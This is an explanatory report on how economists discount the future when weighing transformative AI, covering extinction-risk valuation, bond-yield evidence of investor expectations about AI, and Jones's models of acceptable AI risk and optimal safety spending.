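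A^α · x^β, with β greater than both α and 1, and α above zero.

Better technology is more dangerous if nobody does anything about it, since α is positive. But because β is greater than α, people can hold the danger constant and still get richer. For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology improves a hundredfold, consuming a tenth of what is possible keeps the danger where it was, and people are still ten times as rich as before. If they then halve their consumption, the danger falls to a quarter of its original level.

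How much wellbeing people lose by halving their consumption depends on how rich they are. Under the utility function 7 − 1/c, halving consumption from today's level lowers wellbeing by 17 percent, but halving it from ten times that level lowers wellbeing by only 1.4 percent. Richer people are therefore willing to buy much more safety, so the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have found for pollution.

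In this model, if humanity is passing through a dangerous period on its way to a safer and richer one, faster progress shortens the time in danger, a conclusion that supporters of a pause would resist. The prospect of a valuable future also gives people reason to take more care now. If progress stops while the yearly risk stays above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

The conclusion depends on someone choosing x sensibly for the whole world, because being rich does not help people buy safety if none of them can buy it alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails extremely badly. There is some reason to expect such a failure with AI. Shulman and Thornley point out that companies and countries racing to build advanced AI may cut corners, and that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy it.

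The effect of acceleration also depends on the kind of danger. In the main model, risk depends on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration has an ambiguous effect if risk depends instead on how fast technology changes. If each new technology is a separate gamble with fixed odds, reaching the gambles sooner doesn't change the total risk, but refusing some of them reduces it. By this reasoning, a pause can help a great deal if it gives researchers time to improve the odds, but does no good if it only delays a fixed gamble.

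### Pricing the prevention of a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply the American method directly to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They want to show that the US government should spend far more on preventing them even if future generations count for nothing.

The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, he puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Combining these gives a risk of at least 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years is then about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

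They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better laboratory security, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The valuation then takes three steps:

1. At least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
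2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent, as if every death came at the end of the decade and every cost at the start, reduces this to $646 billion.

They do discount lives, at the highest official rate, and they hold the VSL fixed. Both choices weaken the case for the package. It still passes the cost-benefit test because the discounting covers only a decade, and on these figures it would pass at any rate up to about 12 percent a year. With the main VSL of $11.8 million, a 3 percent rate and what they consider a better estimate of the risk reduction, 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

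The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number here. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and assert that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They admit that a full defence would need more detail. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the benefits at a 7 percent discount rate would be $323 billion, and the package would fail their most cautious test.

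How lives are discounted would matter much more under explosive growth. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year during the decade, ρ is 1 percent and η is 2, the Ramsey rule gives very different present values for the same $1.27 trillion. With a fixed VSL, the lives are worth $155 billion today, and the package fails. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, they are worth $423 billion, and it barely passes. If the growth term cancels, they are worth $1.15 trillion.

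### Extinction is not a small change

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from people's choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. They look at the extra pay for dangerous jobs or at purchases of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or they ask people directly. Multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, which cannot be true of large risks because people run out of money.

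With the utility function 7 − 1/c, the consumption people would give up to avoid a risk is roughly proportional to that risk only when it is small. To avoid a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life, an average person would give up 5.7 percent of that year's consumption, close to the 6 percent that simple multiplication implies. To avoid a 10 percent chance, they would give up 37.5 percent rather than 60 percent. To avoid a 50 percent chance, they would give up 75 percent, while multiplication implies three times their consumption.

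The growth term still cancels despite this problem. Instead of using dollars, an analyst can compare the wellbeing that extinction would destroy, e^(−ρt)·u(c_t) for each person in each year, with the wellbeing given up to prevent it. This comparison doesn't require future marginal utility. Freeman and Groom recommend a similar approach for the largest public projects, in which analysts assess welfare explicitly instead of applying a standard discount rate.

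In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, which would support more caution. Lashkari also questions this equivalence, and raises existential catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as a permanent concentration of political power. The growth term would not discount the harm from those either, provided that people lose wellbeing directly and not just money.

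### Pricing lives far outside the evidence

All the evidence on what people pay for safety comes from people with roughly today's incomes. Under explosive growth, the calculation extends this evidence to people thousands of times richer, with strange results. With η at 2, someone who consumes $324 million a year would pay about $17 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of life, while an average American today would pay 24 cents. This gap follows from assuming that an extra dollar is almost worthless to the very rich, which may be true, but no wage study could confirm it.

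The same function also gives implausible results for the poor. Utility falls to zero at a seventh of today's American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that living on any less is worse than death. Yet billions of people live on less and try hard to stay alive. Under logarithmic utility, the zero point is about $100 a year, which is much more plausible.

These failures affect the price of a future life more than its present value. The present value depends on how much wellbeing a year of life contains, however many dollars the very rich would pay for it. With η at 2, that wellbeing is at most 7, compared with 6 today. An analyst who distrusts even that difference can count every life-year equally, at 6, which lowers the value of a life-year lost in year 30 from 5.2 to 4.4 years of today's consumption.

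### People who are not yet born

If a catastrophe happens soon, most of the people it kills are already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the value of their package from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than it costs. Far fewer victims of a catastrophe in 2100 would be people alive today, so an analyst who counts only them would find little reason to prevent it.

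Extinction also prevents later people from existing. Whether that is a loss in addition to the deaths is a question about population ethics that can't be settled by choosing a discount rate. Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid it. They argue that if governments treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. This argument about political feasibility leaves open whether the loss is real.

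For anyone who does count future people, the result depends mainly on the rate of pure time preference, ρ. Suppose extinction ends a population that would otherwise have stayed the same size indefinitely, with each person's utility close to the maximum of 7. The loss per person in that population is worth about 470 years of today's consumption at Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent, and 7,000 years at Stern's 0.1 percent. The choice between these rates changes the value of the loss fifteenfold, whereas it barely affects the present value of a fixed sum of money when growth is 30 percent a year.

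## What interest rates and investment returns say about the rate

The calculations so far take growth from a forecast and choose ρ and η separately. The descriptive approach, which Nordhaus used in the climate dispute, takes r from the returns on bonds and other investments. If investors expected AI to make people many times richer within a few decades, long-term interest rates should already be high.

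### Why growth and extinction would both raise interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the Ramsey rule to describe how people save. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, savings become scarce and the real (after-inflation) interest rate rises. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, the real rate would rise from 3 to 31 percent if growth were certain to go from 2 to 30 percent.

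Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people save less when they doubt they will live to spend the money. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about two percentage points to the real rate, just as a higher ρ would. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the follow-up paper by Chow and colleagues, cites evidence that individuals provide less for the future when they expect shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is very little evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates.

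Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. The company that builds transformative AI might also be privately owned, or a government might nationalise it.

### What the data show

Chow and colleagues measure real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. They compare the real rate at the end of each year with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The Canadian and Australian data cover only the 10-year horizon. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, but the growth periods overlap heavily, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than plotted points.

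They also use surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. This average corresponds to η in the Ramsey rule. At face value, it means that raising growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to the real rate, roughly half as much as if η were 1. Noise in the data may have lowered the estimate. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in real rates, so a modest rise in rates could easily have some other cause.

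Interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their original essay. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of minus 2.4 percent. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or fatal, in the next 30 to 50 years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

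The strength of this evidence depends on the horizon. The limit from the earlier section on uncertain growth, −ln(1 − p)/t, also applies to bond yields. Here p is the chance that, by the time the bond matures, people are either extinct or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them.

| Chance p | Most it can add to a 10-year real yield | Most it can add to a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
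| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low 10-year yields are therefore good evidence that investors did not think such an outcome likely within a decade. Low 30-year yields are much weaker evidence, because a 10 percent chance adds at most 0.4 percentage points to them, and that is hard to detect when nobody knows what the yield would be without AI.

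### Real yields in 2026

Long-term real rates have since risen a good deal. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) gives a monthly average of 2.66 percent for April. On 20 August the US Treasury auctioned 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest at such an auction since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, a 3 percent yield corresponds to ordinary growth of 2 percent.

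If AI alone explained the rise from 1.6 to about 3 percent, investors would have gone from ignoring extinction and extreme abundance to giving them a combined chance of about one in three within 30 years. But Tipswatch mostly blames an inflation shock for the rise in real yields during 2026, and Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributes a further jump in ordinary bond yields in September to strong economic data and renewed fear of inflation. Inflation alone would raise ordinary yields but not real ones, yet Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was real.

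Halperin still thinks investors do not expect explosive growth soon. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, high for recent decades but within historical norms. He called the argument a "simple gut check" that can detect expectations of 10 or 30 percent growth, but not easily 5 percent. He also said that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates already. That borrowing could push up yields well before consumers become richer.

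### What happens to yields when new models come out

If investors expect AI to speed up growth, yields should rise when a new model is better than they expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields fell in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI*. The paper now covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

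To check whether this was chance, they drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured the change in yields around them. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13 percent, so the result is only suggestive.

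They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved the expected arrival of general AI closer or further away around the time of each release. The 17 releases where it moved closer account for most of the fall in yields. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

Under a standard model of bond prices, the results have two possible interpretations, both hard to believe. One is that, with η at 2, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. The other is that the releases together lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 2.9 percentage points. Their initial estimate would then have been at least 2.9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real yield of only 1.6 percent at the end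 of 2022.

Economists have interpreted the findings in opposite ways. An earlier version of the paper covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and Tyler Cowen answered the question in its title with "No" in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. They leave open what investors think AI will do.

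A second study reaches a similar result with narrower windows. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. This rate rose by about one percentage point between its low in 2020 or 2021 and 2025. But in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the model used to estimate it. The two studies share most of their dates, so the second is only partly independent confirmation. Investors may also learn about AI on other days, for example from company spending plans.

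Other explanations for the fall in yields do not require pessimism about growth. Good news about AI could enrich people who save most of their gains, partly in bonds. It could also make US government debt look safer by raising expected tax revenue, though Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the price of insurance against a government default. The asset manager PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that about half of the fall came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors require for holding long-term bonds. That half reflects a greater willingness to hold long-term bonds rather than lower expected interest rates.

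Policymakers disagree too. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise the long-run real rate. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that AI holds down inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply lower rates.

### Does faster growth have to raise rates?

The Ramsey rule assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less useful. Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also brings better products and new ones. If money will buy much better things in future, people may want to save more now, and interest rates could fall before transformative AI arrives. For example, someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2050 has a reason to save for it.

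Chow and colleagues accept that real rates could stay unchanged if new goods kept marginal utility high, or if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, though extinction risk would still raise rates. But many new products appeared during the decades they studied, and real rates still tended to rise with expected growth. AI would have to bring far more novelty per unit of growth to break the link between growth and rates completely. If it did, the growth term in a planner's discount rate would also be small, so a fixed sum lost later would keep much of its value.

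Another objection is that only a few investors believe in transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that prices depend more on how much money believers have than on how many believers there are, so a few large funds could move prices. They estimate that if investors were wrong, at least $1 trillion could be made in the US government bond market alone.

A bet on higher interest rates is less attractive than it sounds, because it pays off when other investors change their minds, and that may take decades. If they do so only after growth has exploded, the money will hardly matter to the investor, who can't collect it at all if humanity goes extinct. Someone convinced that AI will succeed might prefer to buy shares in AI companies.

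Even that may be hard, because ordinary investors cannot buy much of the most valuable AI capital. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI displacing their consumption. These investors cannot trade privately owned AI capital, so their insurance is incomplete. In such a market, high share prices and moderate bond yields can both be consistent with a serious belief in transformative AI.

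### Saving to own capital before AI arrives

If AI takes over all work, income will go to whoever owns the AI, which gives people a reason to save as much as possible beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that this could raise interest rates, even though more saving normally lowers them.

In Maresca's model, AI arrives at an unknown date, replaces all human labour and raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns then. Bonds do not count as capital, so a household that lends money gives up some of its future AI labour and demands a high interest rate to make up for it. Saving pushes down the ordinary return on capital, but owners accept the lower return because capital also entitles them to AI labour.

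Maresca uses two sets of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus. With η at 1, one-year rates start at 9.9 percent under Cotra's forecast and 16.3 percent under Metaculus's, compared with about 3 percent when there is no race for capital. Households at first save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because they all save equally, nobody ends up with a larger share.

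A later paper by Maresca gives nearly the opposite answer. Its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model with differing investors in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Chow and colleagues had argued that wealthy people's wish to spend early would dominate, and that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit almost everyone.

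Risk can also cancel most of the effect of growth. Wachter and Wachter find that the safe rate would rise by only about half a percentage point even with growth of about 7 percent. With η at 1 and no uncertainty, an increase in growth from 2 to 7 percent would raise the safe rate by five percentage points.

| Model | What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | 30% growth, for certain | 31% |
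| Maresca, no race for capital | 30% growth from an unknown date | 5.7–7.2% over 30 years |
| Maresca, race for capital | 30% growth from an unknown date | 12.2–12.5% over 30 years |
| Wachter and Wachter | About 7% growth, with large risks | Half a point above normal |
| Maresca's later model, in Marginal Revolution | 11% growth, unevenly shared | Near zero |

The actual 30-year yield of about 3 percent is far below the figures in the first three rows, so if those models are right, investors as a group probably do not share those forecasts. The yield is consistent with either of the last two rows.

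### Could a fund compensate the losers?

Nordhaus's argument that money can earn more in other investments looks much stronger if AI raises the return on capital to 20 percent a year. At that rate, about $4,200 invested now would grow to $1 million in 30 years. At 3 percent, it would take about $412,000. Spending more than $4,200 today to prevent a $1 million loss in year 30 would then seem wasteful, because a fund could compensate the people harmed for less. This argument does not depend on the values chosen for ρ or η.

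It depends on earning the 20 percent return from the start. If investments earn 3 percent for 15 years and 20 percent for the next 15, the fund needs about $42,000, ten times as much. A pause would also delay the high returns, so an analyst cannot use them to discount the effects of a pause without first checking whether they would still occur.

An average return of 20 percent is also different from a guaranteed one. In Maresca's later model, the safe rate is close to zero, while shares earn over 20 percentage points more on average. A fund that had to pay $1 million whatever happened would therefore need nearly $1 million today. A fund invested in shares could start with far less, but it might fail just when people needed the money.

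How well AI shares suit a fund that compensates people for losses depends on the kind of loss. The fund could work for workers who lose their jobs because AI succeeds, since AI shares would probably be doing well when they needed the money. But it would be nearly empty when victims needed it after an AI-assisted cyberattack that also wrecked the economy.

As with Nordhaus's climate investments, someone must also create the fund and keep it for those who lose out. Halperin said in a Mercatus Center interview that he had no clear idea how to redistribute the gains from AI and was surprised that so few people were working on it. Unless governments find a way to do so, most of a 20 percent return will go to those who already own the capital.

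Even a well-run fund can only repay a lost salary or the like. It may help the family of someone who has died, but it cannot compensate the person who died. After extinction, there would be nobody to pay and nothing to pay them with. Chow and colleagues note that extinction sets the return on both shares and bonds to minus 100 percent. A high return in a world where people survive is therefore no reason to accept a higher risk of extinction.

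### What a planner can learn from a market rate

The real yield on a government's bonds is the price of moving spending from later taxpayers to present ones. At 3 percent, borrowing $1 million for 30 years means repaying about $2.4 million after inflation. If a planner is certain of 30 percent growth, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, that repayment has a present value of only about $220. Such a planner should be eager to borrow for safety measures and let people thousands of times richer repay the debt. Chow and colleagues give philanthropists similar advice in case investors are underestimating AI. The planner cannot simply use the 3 percent yield as evidence of how much later people will need the money, because it reflects investors' beliefs about growth, not the planner's.

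A market rate also combines causes that call for different policies. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, a real rate of 10 percent could mean that investors expect 9 percent growth, which would make people about 15 times richer in 30 years. It could also mean that they expect 2 percent growth and a 7 percent yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity a 12 percent chance of surviving those 30 years. Competition among households to own capital, as in Maresca's first model, could raise the rate as well. A planner for the whole society has no reason to count that motive, because a household can only increase its share of AI labour at the expense of others.

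Andrews and Farboodi offer a test that partly separates these causes, though it does not measure the probability of extinction. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not alter the ratio of their prices. For longer maturities, the ratio changed around the time of AI releases, so something besides the probability of extinction must have changed.

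If fear of extinction has raised the market rate, a planner should discount only for danger that the project cannot change, as Beard and Kaczmarek argued about ρ. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 percent, so the chance that anyone will be alive in 30 years is 55 percent. A planner deciding whether to build a bridge should reduce its benefits in year 30 by 45 percent, because there may be nobody left to use it. But a measure that removed the risk would raise the chance of survival from 55 to 100 percent. If the planner discounted the measure's benefits by the same 45 percent, a greater danger would make prevention seem less worthwhile.

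## Discounting in models of whether to build transformative AI at all

Several economists have modelled the choice between building transformative AI, which brings fast growth and some chance of extinction, and not building it. Each model yields a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building the AI still raises expected welfare. Because extinction destroys lives and not just money, the growth term mostly cancels in these models, as it does for any life lost later. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, does not cancel, so one might expect it to decide the answer.

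The philosopher Toby Ord sets ρ at zero in his own work. He points out that at 1 percent a year, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damage today. He writes that disagreements about how much existential risk to accept for economic benefits almost always come from ρ. He was therefore surprised that ρ makes no difference in the first of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Charles Jones paper that supplied the earlier method for pricing a year of life.

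### A model without pure time preference

Jones imagines a society that runs a powerful AI for T years and then switches it off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, he lets all T years of growth and danger arrive at once, at the start. Survivors then consume the same amount forever. A constant stream of wellbeing u(c) has a present value of u(c)/ρ, so expected welfare per person is

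e^(−δT) · u(c_0·e^(gT)) / ρ.

Halving ρ doubles this expression for every T, so the best T does not change. The gain from being richer and the loss from extinction both start immediately and last forever, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion.

The best T depends on the value of a life-year. Another year of using AI raises consumption by g but brings a loss of δ times the value of a life-year, so society should continue until that value reaches g/δ. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, society should stop when a life-year is worth ten years of consumption. Jones puts the value for Americans today at six years of consumption.

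| η | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent, the ratio g/δ is 5. A life-year is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever η in the table is right. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration.

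ρ is irrelevant in Jones's model because the model assumes that everything happens at once. Houlden's (2024) blog post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model so that the danger builds up year by year and the economy grows by 2 percent a year once the AI is off. With η just above 1, the optimal time to use the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

In a model like this, the planner's decision depends heavily on ρ. Under logarithmic utility and with a constant population, the planner should stop when the logarithm of consumption has risen by 2 − 0.02/ρ. That takes 15 years if ρ is 4 percent and 10 years if it is 2 percent. At 1 percent or less, the planner should not start. A more patient planner stops sooner because they give more weight to the ordinary growth that people would have enjoyed without AI, which extinction would also end.

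### The growth term inside a welfare formula

Jones's second model spreads growth over time, and society decides once whether to adopt the AI. If it does, either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in each year, so births raise the total and deaths lower it. Jones sets time preference net of births at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, which gives a net discount rate of 2 percent on total utility. If births match deaths, the rate of time preference, ρ, is 2 percent, a little above the rate Nordhaus used in 2007.

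For η above 1, with today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person now alive is

ū/(ρ − b + m) − [1/(η − 1)] · 1/(ρ − b + m + (η − 1)g),

where b is the birth rate, m is mortality and ū is the ceiling on yearly utility. The first part is what people would get if they lived at the ceiling from the start. The second part is the total shortfall from it. Growth closes the shortfall at a rate of (η − 1)g a year, so that amount joins the discount rate in the second part and nowhere else. The same expression, (η − 1)g, governed losses that grow with the economy, since people's total consumption also grows at g.

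With η at 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, and the cutoff takes four steps:

1. Living at the ceiling forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
3. With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.33, which leaves about 341.7.
4. The gamble pays if the chance of survival exceeds (350 − 25)/(350 − 8.33), or 95.1 percent. The risk cutoff is 4.9 percent.

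Making growth five times as fast therefore raises welfare by only about 5 percent. Even infinite consumption would only remove the remaining shortfall of 8.33.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", the moment when growth becomes infinite. That is roughly true in the lower two rows, but not in the first, where the cutoff rises from 35 to 93 percent. If η is 1 or lower, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer an η above 1.

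The low cutoffs in the lower rows depend on a fixed ceiling. Houlden reports Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that nobody could buy 1,000 years ago. If AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and ordinary growth never did, the 4.9 percent cutoff would become 17 percent. But ordinary growth also brings new products, so the true effect would be smaller.

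### Patience can raise the cutoff or lower it

The next table recalculates Jones's model for other net discount rates, with 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality. If the population is constant, the net rate is ρ.

| Net discount rate | Cutoff if η = 1 | Cutoff if η = 2 | Cutoff if η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2% (Jones) | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
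| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

A lower discount rate makes the planner accept more risk in one column and less in the other two. Under logarithmic utility, the extra wellbeing from AI grows by the same amount every year without limit. After a century it is as large as all the wellbeing people would have had without AI. Most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a patient planner will accept a large risk to get it.

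With η at 2, the extra wellbeing from AI peaks at 0.53 units a year after about 20 years. It falls to 0.14 by year 100, because ordinary growth has brought people close to the upper limit on wellbeing. Extinction would still remove nearly 7 units in that year and every later one. A patient planner gives more weight to these later years, when the potential loss is much larger than the gain. Jones makes the same point about infinite consumption, where the cutoff for acceptable risk falls to zero as the net discount rate does.

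Raising the net rate from 1 to 5 percent, a range that covers most of the values in the climate debate, changes the cutoff by a factor of 2.5 if η is 1 and 1.6 if η is 2. Raising η from 1 to 2 divides the cutoff by 14 at a net rate of 1 percent and by 3.5 at 5 percent. ρ has an effect of similar size only with a rate near Stern's 0.1 percent.

When η is 2 or 3, greater patience lowers the cutoff if mortality is unchanged but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers time preference net of births to −0.45 percent. With infinite consumption and unchanged mortality, this reduces the cutoff for η = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, and the cutoff is nearly the same for η = 3.

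The 91 percent comes from comparing the values of the two futures. The net discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The rate is lower with AI because deaths fall while births stay at their old rate, which makes the population grow half a percentage point a year faster, indefinitely. A planner who hardly discounts gives that extra growth great weight. Living at the ceiling with AI is therefore worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000, against about 1,230 for the future without it.

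This is a doubtful basis for accepting a 90 percent chance of extinction. Jones replies that permanent population growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who does not discount at all would still accept a 50 percent risk. His example shows that longer lives can justify large risks, but it also lowers the tolerated chance of extinction from more than 90 percent to 50 percent.

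A later version of the model, described by Houlden, separates people's discount rate for their own later years from society's discount rate for later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the value of a lifetime at the utility ceiling rises by a third. With infinite consumption and bounded utility, the cutoff is then about 25 percent, and it no longer approaches 100 percent as society discounts later generations less.

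Another blog post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, covers the case where AI also changes the birth rate. If population growth rises from 1 to 2 percent a year, the cutoff is 52 percent when the planner counts every extra person equally. It drops to 36 percent if the value of population is logarithmic, and to 8 percent if that value flattens out faster than a logarithm. Population ethics therefore enters the net discount rate through the birth rate, so ρ is not the only ethical input.

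In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish a person's own risk of death, which having children can partly or fully offset, from the risk of human extinction, which nothing can offset. They find that only extinction risk is an indispensable part of the discount rate. Jones's formula is consistent with theirs on this point, since equal birth and death rates cancel out.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

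In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much it is worth spending to reduce the danger. In his model, a single extinction risk comes at the end of a ten-year period, and people can reduce that risk by giving up part of their consumption during the decade.

The baseline risk is 1 percent. Spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5 percent. η is 2, and the yearly discount factor is 0.99, equivalent to a ρ of about 1 percent. The value of a statistical life is $10 million, which makes the remaining life of an average 40-year-old worth about 180 years of consumption. Future generations are given no weight.

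Jones gives almost no reason for choosing a discount factor of 0.99. He lists it among parameters he calls "more conventional" than those describing the danger, and then says he chooses it. He adds that the factor could also include other extinction risks, such as asteroids, but expects these to be too small to matter much.

In the baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

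Ignoring the discount factor makes little difference to his result. Solving his equation again with no discounting gives 16.9 percent of GDP, and a yearly factor of 0.95 gives 11.4 percent. The choice of η matters about as little, with 18 percent when η is 1 and 14.2 percent when η is 3.

Both results arise because Jones takes the value of a life from the VSL, which already reflects how people discount their own later years. The factor of 0.99 therefore covers only the decade before the danger arrives. In this model, η can't change the value of a life and affects only how much utility people lose by giving up consumption now.

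Other inputs matter more. Halving either the risk or the value of a statistical life (VSL) cuts optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. An earlier draft, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025), adds one future generation the size of the present population, raising optimal spending to 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. He kept the yearly discount factor and η fixed. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. With everything else at baseline, optimal spending would be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent.

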